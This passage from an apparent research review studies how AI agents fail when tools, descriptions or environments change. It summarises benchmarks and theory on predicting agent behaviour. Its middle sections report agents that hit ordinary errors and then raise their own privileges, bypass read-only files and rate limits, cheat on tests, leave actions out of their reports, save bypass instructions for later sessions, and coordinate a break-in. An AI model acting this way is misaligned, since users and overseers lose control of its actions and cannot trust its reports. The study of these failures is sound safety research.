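| Training on varied interfaces, neutral names | 54.2% |
| The same, with the consistency penalty | 56.1% |

The predictions held in this test, but the penalty itself added only about 2 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from hiding the names and varying the interfaces.

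Results with the penalty were worse on other tests. On tasks with corrupted tool and parameter names, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 40 per cent with the penalty and 49 per cent with varied training alone. In simulated customer service for a shop, it scored 57 with the penalty and 67 after ordinary training, even with the interface unchanged. Tajdini and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

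Training on altered interfaces can also teach a new shortcut. When Tajdini and colleagues added only one similar tool to each training task, Qwen2.5-3B learned to rely on the order of the list. Its accuracy was 71 per cent when the better tool came before the worse one, and 17 per cent when it came after. Adding worse copies of all the tools and shuffling the list narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 61 and 47 per cent. BERT had learned a similar shortcut when it began to reject every pair with a passive first sentence.

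The consistency penalty raised AgentLM-7B's WebShop score with "find" and "press" from 5.5 to 76.0. But when Tajdini and colleagues swapped the two original names, so that "click" meant search and "search" meant click, the model scored zero both before and after the extra training. They therefore recommend keeping the neutral names when the agent is in use.

### Descriptions and larger models

An agent can fail because a tool's description leaves out something the agent needs to know. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up the year a scientific work appeared. Asked about Newton's law of gravitation, the agent enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title and gets no useful answer. If the description says that the tool needs the full title, the agent enters the Latin title of Newton's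 book and succeeds. An agent that read the original description carefully could make the same mistake, so the failure is not evidence of a shortcut.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to rewrite descriptions of tools it had not seen. GPT-4.1 completed 44.6 per cent of multi-step tasks with the new descriptions, compared with 33.5 per cent using the originals. The benefit was especially large when the agent had more than 150 tools to choose from. On a different set of tasks, Gemini-3-pro-preview gained at most 1.4 points.

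False descriptions may do more harm than missing tools. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the tools available to a model called Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points, while adding or removing a tool lowered it by about 5. The groups were small, so these drops amount to about four tasks out of 19 for false descriptions and one out of roughly 20 for adding or removing a tool. The result is still plausible, because a missing tool produces an error that the agent can notice, while a falsely described tool still runs.

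Larger models' scores generally seem to fall less. GPT-4o-mini's score fell only from 86.5 to 84.0 per cent under Chattopadhyay and colleagues' more severe changes. Xu and colleagues tested ten recent models on office tasks. Averaged over 12 kinds of change, GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. Only three of the 12 concern tools. The rest alter the user's request, the instructions or the notes from earlier steps, so the figures don't show how well either model handles a renamed tool.

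More direct evidence comes from GPT-5-mini, which had not had the fine-tuning that Gu and colleagues blame for shortcuts. In PIPE, new names had little effect on it in most environments, but on AgentBench's WebShop it scored 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with codes. A forecaster who looked only at whether a model had been fine-tuned on the old names would not have predicted this drop. Repeating PIPE's renaming on the strongest current models would show whether they still have such weaknesses.

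## When an assumption behind a working strategy fails

Besides renaming a tool, someone may move a file, lock a folder or install a new version of a program in an agent's environment. Most of these changes don't affect the agent's task, and a forecaster needs to know beforehand which ones will. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) try to work this out from an agent's successes. Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), applies to agents that work by typing commands into a terminal.

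### From successful runs to a list of assumptions

Each task has an instruction, an environment and a grader, which is a program that checks the result. AGNI changes only the environment. It uses GPT-5.5 for each of these steps:

1. Attempt the original task eight times, and keep it only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. Read the records of these attempts and list what the successful strategies took for granted. An assumption may concern what the agent will see, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how programs behave.
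3. Propose changes that would each make one assumption false, and describe how an agent that doesn't adapt would fail.
4. Build the changed environment and write a new reference solution for it. Keep the change only if the new solution passes and the original reference solution fails.
5. Attempt the changed task eight times. Keep it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success involves a real adaptation and no attempt cheats the grader.

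For example, an agent may save its results in a folder called /workspace. The instruction didn't guarantee write access to the folder, but the strategy worked because the agent had it. AGNI makes the folder read-only, so the agent has to discover the problem and find a way round it, perhaps by restoring write access. Restoring access counts as success in the test, although outside a test someone might have locked the folder on purpose.

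The adaptation gap is the difference that the change makes to an agent's success rate:

adaptation gap = P(success on the original task) − P(success on the changed task).

### What a broken assumption costs

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three collections. The table shows the results for one collection, Endless Terminals.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success lost |
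|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 37% |

Average success also fell from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent on TB-Lite and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

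Singh and colleagues conclude that success on ordinary tasks does not reliably predict how well a model adapts. On Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4-mini came second on the original tasks but fourth on the changed ones. But on TB-Lite, the seven models ranked in the same order on the original and changed tasks. A forecaster with no theory could therefore have used ordinary scores to predict much of the ranking, but not the size of the losses. Kimi-2.6 and GPT-5.4-mini were less than 2 percentage points apart on the original Endless Terminals tasks and 13 points apart on the changed ones.

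To find out how much of the loss came from not knowing about the change, the researchers added to the instruction a note describing the change but not suggesting a remedy. They tried this only on Endless Terminals, where the note recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the adaptation gap, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across models. The rest of the gap can't be due to failing to notice the change. Some changed tasks are harder even for an agent that knows what is different.

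### How much of the drop was built in

The rules for keeping a task guarantee part of the drop. AGNI discards any change that leaves the original reference solution working, which removes many harmless changes from the test. It also instructs GPT-5.5 to look for changes that will cause less careful agents to fail. Singh and colleagues then selected a mixture of mild and severe changes, graded partly by how much each had hurt GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models in the test. The average gap therefore does not estimate how often agents fail when real software changes. GPT-5.5 rated 72 per cent of the changes as clearly realistic, but this rating covers only whether they could happen, not how common they are.

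The rules don't guarantee the whole drop, though. A reference solution is a fixed script that can't react to an unexpected error, so an agent may succeed where the script fails.

The other six models provide better evidence for the method, because they could have solved the same tasks without depending on the assumptions drawn from GPT-5.5's runs. Across all seven models and three collections, 90.7 to 99.0 per cent of runs on the changed tasks used the component that AGNI had changed, such as a particular command or folder. The highest figure for a model other than GPT-5.5 was 98.4 per cent. At most 2.7 per cent of successful runs avoided the changed component.

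An agent can use a component without relying on a particular assumption about it. For example, it can list the files in a folder without needing to write there. Some failures also had nothing to do with the change. The highest share was for Grok-4.20 on TB-Lite, where 10 per cent of failed runs never touched the changed component. Still, agents used the same components about as often on the original tasks, which suggests that these components were part of their normal strategies.

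For these six models, AGNI's descriptions of expected failures are conditional predictions, because GPT-5.5 wrote them before the models attempted the changed tasks. Comparing each failure with its description would test whether the predictions were also right about how the models failed. The pipeline discarded changes that did not alter GPT-5.5's own behaviour as expected, so we would need to know how many it discarded to judge the predictions about GPT-5.5. A stricter test would keep every change, whatever the agents did, and add changes of similar size that break no listed assumption. If the assumption lists are useful, agents should fail much less often on the added changes.

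### Why the size of a change is a poor guide

A forecaster who measures how different a new environment is from the old one may still need a list of the assumptions behind a strategy. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. In its simulation, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The paper measures novelty by how far the actual movements of the cart and pole differ from what an agent trained in the old environment would expect.

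Changing the strength of the agent's push raised this measure, and so did adding a steady sideways force. But the agent balanced the pole just as well over a wide range of push strengths, while the sideways force made it do worse. This is probably because the right direction to push is usually the same whether the push is strong or weak, but a sideways force can change it.

Boult and colleagues therefore add a measure of regret, the agent's loss minus the loss from the best available action. Regret identifies the changes that matter, but only after someone has seen how the agent performs. AGNI's assumption list gives a forecaster a reason to expect harm beforehand. It implies that locking /workspace will matter to an agent that saves its results there, but not to one that saves them elsewhere.

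A forecaster also cannot rely on a single ranking of the types of change from most to least harmful, because the ranking can differ between sets of tasks. On a set of office tasks, Xu and colleagues found that errors in written procedures did slightly more damage than any other change. On a second set, which involved using several software applications, leaving information out of the user's request did by far the most damage.

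An assumption list covers only the strategies that appeared in the recorded runs, and only the assumptions that GPT-5.5 recognised in them. A new model with a different strategy would need a new list.

### From noticing a change to revising the strategy

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge how far agents progressed on the changed Endless Terminals tasks. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was wrong almost equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent and successfully revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent, compared with 55.3 and 47.1 per cent for Grok-4.20.

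The judge was also GPT-5.5, which may have made GPT-5.5's reasoning easier for it to follow. The reasoning settings differed too, with GPT-5.5 on a high setting and Grok-4.20 running without extended reasoning. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning, and its success rate fell by the smallest proportion on these tasks.

Weaker models often repeated an approach that had already failed. Grok-4.20 did this at least once in 41 per cent of runs, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, Grok-4.20's next step was another retry 45 per cent of the time. If that chance stayed the same at every step, Grok-4.20 would retry about twice in a row on average, and an agent would very rarely send the same failed command forty times.

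Diagnosis also seemed to make revisions more effective. When Grok-4.20 revised its strategy after diagnosing the problem, it completed 64 per cent of tasks, compared with 20 per cent when it revised without a diagnosis. All seven models completed more tasks when they diagnosed the problem first, but problems that are easier to diagnose may also be easier to fix.

In these tasks, the change interferes with the agent's usual strategy. When that strategy still works, agents respond much less to unexpected information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment, for example in a file called solution.sh. On Terminal-Bench, the solution appeared in the agent's terminal output in 79 to 81 per cent of runs, but agents opened or ran it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday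 apps, more than 90 per cent of runs displayed a help page explaining that one command would return the complete solution, but agents used that command in fewer than 7 per cent.

The agents seldom appear to have rejected the leaked solution deliberately. Engländer and colleagues used a model to review two agents' reasoning in runs that had not used the solution. The review found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and at most 5 per cent in which an agent preferred its own approach. In most of the other runs, the agent never mentioned the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. When the researchers prompted one agent to reflect as soon as the file appeared, its use of the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 37 to 53 per cent. They attribute the problem to a lack of environmental curiosity, the tendency to investigate unexpected but relevant observations.

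A change can also be hard to notice when it harms the agent without producing an error message. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had agents work out a hidden rule linking their choices to rewards, then changed the rule without telling them. Agents could detect the change only from worse results or new experiments. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 out of 100 for how accurately it identified what had changed, GPT-6 Sol 48 and GPT-6 Luna 10. These scores combine noticing with diagnosis, so they don't show which was harder.

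### Training on broken assumptions

If agents rely on assumptions because they always hold in training, breaking some of them during training should help. Singh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The training sets all had the same number of tasks, and none included any test tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
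|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Original tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| Original tasks and changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Original tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Training on original tasks widened the adaptation gap from 29 to 46 percentage points. When tasks changed, however, the model kept about a fifth of its success both before and after this training, so the wider gap does not mean that it became more fragile. Adding changed tasks to the training raised that share to about half, as an ecological account would predict.

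The test changes also came from AGNI, so the model may partly have learned what kinds of change GPT-5.5 tends to invent. The benefit was small on TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks was 2.7 per cent after training on the original tasks alone and 5.0 per cent after training on both versions of the same tasks.

For the last row of the table, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then rewarded it when, after a failure, it used a "diagnose" or "revise" label and attempted a new fix. The model used one of these labels soon after 88 per cent of failures, up from 32 per cent, but its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9 to 25.1 per cent. It had learned to produce the labels without getting better at solving the problem. Engländer and colleagues had similar difficulty training agents to use unexpected information.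 None of the three methods they tried helped, including removing and restoring files partway through a task.

### Predicting recovery

A forecaster can use a list of assumptions to predict where an agent is likely to run into trouble, but not whether it will recover. In one TB-Lite task, GPT-5.4-mini had to start a server in the background, and AGNI had blocked nohup, the command that agents usually used for this. In one run, the agent read the error log, identified the cause and started the server without nohup. In another run with the same model, task and blocked command, it kept trying commands that used nohup and failed.

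A model's record in one setting may not help much in predicting its performance in another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the smallest share of its success of any model on Endless Terminals, but the largest on the office tasks in Xu and colleagues' study, where its success rate fell from 88 to 47 per cent. More reasoning does not always help. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, but Kimi-2.6 did better at medium effort than at high.

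Recovery can also differ greatly between successive versions of a model. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools with meaningless names and shuffled some of the names between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every series of five tasks with or without the shuffling, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate fell from 60 to 35 per cent when names were shuffled. Many agents kept testing ideas that had already failed or searched through all the tools, instead of using what they already knew to narrow the search.

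As with the dead command, a forecaster can multiply the separate rates to see how much recovery matters. Suppose /workspace is read-only in 5 per cent of runs and 90 per cent of runs need to write there. If the agent recovers 80 per cent of the time, the locked folder will cause 0.9 per cent of all runs to fail. If it recovers only 40 per cent of the time, 2.7 per cent will fail. AGNI helps to estimate how often a strategy relies on the broken assumption, but a forecaster still has to measure how often the agent recovers from that kind of change.

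## When ordinary errors lead agents to misbehave

An agent that restored its own access to a locked folder passed the AGNI tests, but the same action would have been misbehaviour if someone had locked the folder on purpose. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ordinary errors lead agents to take actions like this when nobody is attacking or deceiving them.

### Seven errors and their controls

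Jha and colleagues gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing the data at a web address, and introduced one of seven errors: a missing file, a missing software library, two kinds of protected file, a web page that did not exist, a page with some details missing, and a website that refused access because of too many requests. For each error, they also ran a control in which the agent received the same request without the error.

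The researchers sorted the unsafe responses into 13 kinds, in five groups:

- going beyond the task, for example by searching through unrelated files
- giving the user a misleading report
- contacting other people without permission
- weakening or getting round security boundaries
- opening or revealing private information

Most of the tests used GPT-5 in four harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. Smaller tests covered seven other models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and a pilot study covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

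Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65 per cent) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. Agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user, including 41 per cent of those they had carried out successfully.

These errors occasionally had real consequences. In a trial run, an agent that could not find a web page searched the site owner's public code repositories and read every text file in them, including one that contained a safety test with dangerous requests. The research team lost access to its OpenAI account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

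The controls suggest that the errors caused the misbehaviour. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same checks found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. These runs had 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 in runs with an error. The comparison leaves out error-free runs that failed, in which agents might also have struggled.

The 65 per cent figure includes unsafe actions that an agent planned but never took, or tried without success. A language model graded the runs, and when a second model checked 150 of the runs it had graded unsafe, the second model agreed on about 82 per cent of them. If the second model was right and the sample was typical, the true share would still be at least 53 per cent.

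The rate also covers only runs in which something has already gone wrong. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 per cent, and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. The two studies define misbehaviour differently, but their rates probably also differ because many real sessions never run into this kind of obstacle.

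### Does the error predict the form of misbehaviour?

The type of error predicted how often agents misbehaved. Across all models except the one in the pilot, the rate ranged from 11 per cent for a missing library to 92 per cent for too many requests. The kinds of misbehaviour also differed by error. The table, calculated from Jha and colleagues' counts for GPT-5, shows how often six of the 13 kinds occurred per 100 runs.

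| Error | Reading files outside the task | Raising its own privileges | Searching the web beyond the task | Getting round remote limits | Contacting other people | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing file | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 7 |
| Missing library | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Permission denied | 10 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Protected file | 38 | 61 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
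| Page not found | 1 | 0 | 31 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| Details missing from page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Too many requests | 0 | 0 | 36 | 61 | 31 | 22 |

Much of this pattern is trivial. Higher privileges don't help an agent find a web page that doesn't exist, and searching the web doesn't help it open a file on the user's computer. A forecaster could fill in most of the zeros by listing the actions that might help in each setting, without knowing how the agent was trained. Some differences also come from the definitions. Reloading a page repeatedly counts as getting round a limit if the website has refused access because of too many requests, but not if the page is missing.

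Contacting people and making false claims are more informative, because agents could do either in every setting. (The email tool only simulated sending messages.) They seldom did either when a library was missing or a page lacked some details, perhaps because of how the requests were worded. In the missing-library tests, the user asked whether a step in a script had run, so an agent could answer fully by reporting the error. When a page lacked some details, the agent could still answer half of the request. With the other five errors, an honest report gave the user none of what they had asked for, and agents misbehaved in between 70 and 92 per cent of runs.

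This is what we would expect if agents misbehave to complete the task. But this explanation came after the results, and there are others. For example, an agent may not notice that a page is missing details, because no error message appears. A researcher could test the first explanation by predicting that misbehaviour will fall, then asking the agent to open a file "or tell me why you can't". Jha and colleagues reworded their requests, but each version asked for the same thing, and the rate of misbehaviour for any one error varied by at most 17 percentage points.

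The harness also affected the kind of misbehaviour. When a page did not exist, GPT-5 made false or unsupported claims in 80 of 120 runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in only 5 of 360 runs in the other three harnesses. It contacted or prepared to contact someone in 65 of 120 runs in the HAL harness, but never in the Claw Code harness. Someone who knew the model and the error but not the harness could easily have predicted the wrong kind of misbehaviour.

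Jha and colleagues drew up their 13 categories from GPT-5's runs and then used them to grade the other models. None of the other models' behaviour needed a new category, but this is weak evidence that the list predicts what new models will do, because the grading model was instructed to use the "other" category extremely rarely.

### Reasoning effort and capability

GPT-5 misbehaved at all four levels of reasoning effort. At higher levels, it generally made more attempts to raise its privileges, weaken a connection's security or get round remote limits.

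Five of the 13 behaviours also became steadily more common as models became more capable, both from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. They included searching beyond the task and getting round remote limits, which both take technical skill. Jha and colleagues treat this as an early indication because they ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. The older and newer models also differ in their training, so capability may not be the only cause.

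### From persistence to misbehaviour

An ecological explanation is that training rewarded persistence. Suppose a finished task receives a reward of 1 and any other outcome receives 0. If a workaround succeeds with probability p, trying it yields an average reward of p, while stopping yields 0. Unless the reward penalizes harm, any workaround with some chance of success is then worth trying, however harmful it is. If an honest report of failure received a reward of s, the agent would do better to stop and report whenever p was less than s.

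The explanation also has to assume that obstacles in training, such as a missing file or a refused command, were usually problems the agent was meant to solve, so agents had no reason to learn to distinguish faults they should fix from limits they should respect. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect GPT-5's training environment, and without other evidence the explanation is as ad hoc as the one about unreliable tools.

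Some evidence comes from making agents more persistent. In the pilot study, Claude Opus 4.8 showed 39 medium- and high-severity behaviours in 40 normal runs, and 52 in 40 runs using a mode that makes it continue until it reaches a goal. In one run, the agent had stopped and recorded that it could not reach a website. The persistence mode made it continue, and it got round the block, then saved instructions for doing so where later sessions could find them. It told the user that it had got round the block but did not mention the saved instructions.

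Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, also attribute persistence to training models to complete tasks. They gave eight models software repairs that became impossible without outside help, for instance because the agent could not edit the code. On average, the agents had enough evidence of this after 7.5 steps but then made 39 more tool calls. All the unsafe requests the researchers detected, such as attempts to read protected credentials, came after that point. If the requests had been spread evenly over the runs, about one in six would have come before it.

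Chen, Zhao and colleagues then added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it for faults the agent could not fix. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after the evidence was available fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. (These rates are far below 65 per cent partly because the study counted only five narrow kinds of unsafe request.) Agents misbehaved less when they had a clear alternative to finishing. But the researchers changed the test environment, not the training environment, so the result doesn't show where the agents' persistence came from.

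### Other explanations

Agents may misunderstand what they are allowed to do. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a language model playing both the user and the computer. When the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, three recent models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13 sessions.

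*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar effect with Anthropic's Claude Code. It went beyond its instructions in 17 per cent of the test scenarios when they did not state what the user had consented to, and in none of the same scenarios when they did. Misunderstanding could therefore explain a large share of these bypasses, but not all of Kimi K3's, because in one session Kimi K3 described the rule as a hard constraint and then looked for ways round it. Moonshot, the model's developer, has speculated that training on long tasks makes it excessively proactive.

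Another explanation is the model's internal state during a run. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity as it processed stories of everyday tasks going well with its activity on stories of tasks going badly. They used the difference to measure how badly a task seemed to be going. They then tested Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The measure rose over the turns before the model cheated.

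When the researchers artificially lowered this state on one task, cheating fell from 97 to 39 per cent. When they raised it on another, cheating rose from 41 to 87 per cent. With the state moderately lowered, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it persisted longer with honest fixes and cheated less. This is a problem for any account that treats misbehaviour as persistence alone. The relationship differed in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, where the state was also high in runs that failed honestly.

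Training could still explain the cheating, since it may have linked the internal state to it. But the state also lets a forecaster measure how the current run is going, and not just what earned rewards in the past.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could train several copies of one model on tasks with obstacles. Each copy would get a different share of impossible tasks, say 0, 25 or 50 per cent, on which it earned a reward for stopping and reporting the problem honestly. The researcher would then test every copy on new kinds of error, with and without an explicit rule against getting round them. The explanations lead to different predictions:

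- If persistence comes from the rewards in training, misbehaviour should fall as the share of rewarded stopping rises, even without an explicit rule.
- If agents misunderstand what they are allowed to do, the rule should remove most misbehaviour in every copy, and the rewards should then make little difference.
- If the internal state is what matters, copies in the same state should misbehave equally often, whatever their training.

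Solvable tasks would have to be part of the test as well, since an agent could avoid misbehaviour by giving up at every error.

The closest experiment so far is in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), which trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning on simulated office work. In some tasks, the model could gain more by breaking a stated limit, such as a cap on its use of an outside service, than by any permitted method. When all the training tasks were of this kind, the model later broke the limit and gained from it in 81 per cent of attempts on one type of task. After the same amount of training with only a quarter of such tasks, the figure was 19 per cent. The instructions stated the limits, so confusion about what was allowed can't easily explain the difference.

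But with longer training, the model trained on the quarter mixture reached a violation rate of 98 per cent. The share of tasks that rewarded a violation affected how fast the model learned to break the limit, but a small share did not keep the final rate low. A forecaster would therefore need to know both what training rewarded and how long it lasted.

Shen also tested a penalty for breaking a limit. On one set of tasks, the original model broke a limit in 27 per cent of attempts, so some of the tendency existed before this training. The rate rose to 75 per cent after training on task rewards alone and fell to 8 per cent after training that included the penalty. On a different kind of work, in which the rules for approving a release changed partway through, the model finished without a violation in 89 per cent of attempts with the penalty and 53 per cent without it.

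These results support the claim that rewards in training can produce misbehaviour that carries over to new settings. But Shen varied how often breaking a limit was rewarded, not how often giving up was rewarded, and every task had a permitted solution. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on impossible tasks, alongside others where the agent had to retry or switch tools, but they gave no reward for correct stopping because they worried that agents would learn to stop too soon. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a reward of 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer, but for reasoning problems rather than agents using tools. If a correct answer earns 1, an attempt with probability p of success earns 2p − 1 on average, so it is better than giving up only when p is above one half.

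An incident in July 2026 is a harder test of whether ecological accounts can predict failures. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. The incident is easy to attribute afterwards to training agents to complete tasks, but the list of misbehaviours that Jha and colleagues had published in May covers only agents getting round limits, not organising with one another to do it.

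## What behaviour in one environment can reveal about another

Any forecast based on past behaviour can miss new kinds of failure, as Jha and colleagues' list did, and observing for longer does not always help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives how much an observer with unlimited data from one environment can infer about an agent's choices in another.

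### An agent with a model of its world

A causal model describes how each variable in a situation depends on the others. Someone with such a model can calculate which values usually occur together and what would happen if someone changed one of the variables. A distribution shift is a change in how some variables get their values, while the rest of the causal model stays the same. For example, a new drug may change what determines patients' blood pressure without changing how blood pressure affects their recovery.

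Bellot and colleagues suppose that an agent behaves as if it had a causal model of its own, whatever actually goes on inside it. They assume that this internal model is right about the effects of every action in the training environment:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every action d.

Here V stands for all the variables, P_d for their real probabilities when the agent takes action d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in its internal model. The agent is also assumed to take the action with the highest expected reward according to that model. The observer sees the situations, actions and rewards in training, but not the internal model.

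The preference gap, Δ, is the internal model's expected reward for action d in the new environment minus its expected reward for another action, d*. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so Δ lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out d* if Δ is positive in every internal model that fits the training data.

### Two treatments and a second drug

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients fall into five equally common types. Observers can see a patient's blood pressure and whether they recover, but not their type.

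| Type | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Recovers | Does not recover |
| 2 | Normal | Recovers | Does not recover |
| 3 | Normal | Does not recover | Recovers |
| 4 | High | Recovers | Recovers |
| 5 | Normal | Does not recover | Does not recover |

The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone high blood pressure. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, who make up 40 per cent of patients. Treatment A cures both types and treatment B cures one. But nobody has seen the other 60 per cent with high blood pressure, so the internal model could contain any recovery rate for them. Across all patients, the model's recovery rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent for A and from 20 to 80 per cent for B. The preference gap for A over B therefore lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer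 can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues confirm this by writing out two complete models that fit the training data exactly. In one, A cures 80 per cent of patients on the second drug and B cures 20 per cent. In the other, A cures 40 per cent and B cures 80 per cent.

Their first theorem gives the general condition. Suppose that the change sets a variable to the value z, the reward Y is either 0 or 1, and the agent has no other information about the case. The observer can rule out d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

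P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z).

The left side is the worst possible result for d, and the right side is the best possible result for d*. If the agent's actions don't affect the variable, and it had the value z in a share q of training cases, we can rewrite the condition as

a − b > (1 − q)/q,

where a and b are the success rates of d and d* in those cases. In the medical example, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the training patients would need to have had high blood pressure. If q is one half or less, the observer can't rule out either action, however different the success rates are.

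This standard is demanding because a prediction has to hold for every possible internal model. Bellot and colleagues do not estimate how likely each model is. A forecaster who only needs to be right most of the time could do better, as McCoy and colleagues did when they predicted that likely text would be easier to decode.

### Knowing what has changed

In the medical example, the observer knows exactly what the second drug does. Often they know only that something about blood pressure will be different. Bellot and colleagues prove that the training data then tell the observer nothing about the agent's preference. For any two actions,

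−1 ≤ Δ ≤ 1,

and some internal model reaches each end of the range, whatever happened in training.

To see why, suppose the change gives every patient the opposite blood pressure to the one they would have had. In one internal model, treatment A could cure all of them and B none, and in another the reverse could be true. Both models would fit the training data, because nobody has seen any of these patients at their new level.

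Data from the new setting can narrow the range. Suppose the system moves to an older population in which 90 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, compared with 40 per cent in training. The table shows how much worse each treatment could be than the other for patients with high blood pressure.

| What the observer knows | Lowest gap for A over B | Lowest gap for B over A |
|---|---|---|
| Something affecting blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |
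| 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure | about −0.55 | −1 |
| A drug gives every patient high blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The observer can't rule out either treatment in any of these cases, since every figure is below zero. The middle row may be too pessimistic, because Bellot and colleagues did not prove that any model reaches those limits.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range again. If the internal model's probabilities can be slightly wrong about the training environment, the −0.4 in the last row becomes about −0.55. The agent might also have learned to pursue something that only resembles recovery. If its measure of success agrees with real recovery at least 90 per cent of the time, the figure becomes −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how that measure relates to real recovery, the figure returns to −1.

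### Seeing the agent in several environments

An observer can learn more if the agent has also trained in environments where part of the change has already happened. Each training environment gives a worst case L and a best case U for every action. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can combine the most useful figures from different environments. In the simple case without further information about the patient,

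Δ ≥ (largest L for d) − (smallest U for d*).

Suppose the new patients will all have high blood pressure and a low-salt diet. In ordinary training, 80 per cent of patients had high blood pressure and half of those were on the diet, so 40 per cent had both. If A cured all the patients with both and B cured half of them, the possible recovery rates are again 40 to 100 per cent for A and 20 to 80 per cent for B. Suppose there was also a second training environment, in which every patient was on the diet and 80 per cent had high blood pressure. If the treatments worked equally well there, the ranges shrink to 80 to 100 per cent for A and 40 to 60 per cent for B. A's lowest possible rate is then 20 percentage points above B's highest, so the system will choose A.

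The second environment helped because it included the diet, one of the things that was going to change. A thousand more patients from the first environment would not have changed the bounds. Similarly, a developer who plans to remove a command can learn more from a few runs without it than from many more runs with it.

Two other papers also distinguish between watching an agent and testing it. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that an observer cannot identify an agent's internal model from its choices alone and also needs outside probes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) builds on a proof that an observer can reconstruct an approximate model of a capable agent's environment by giving the agent many different goals and watching its actions.

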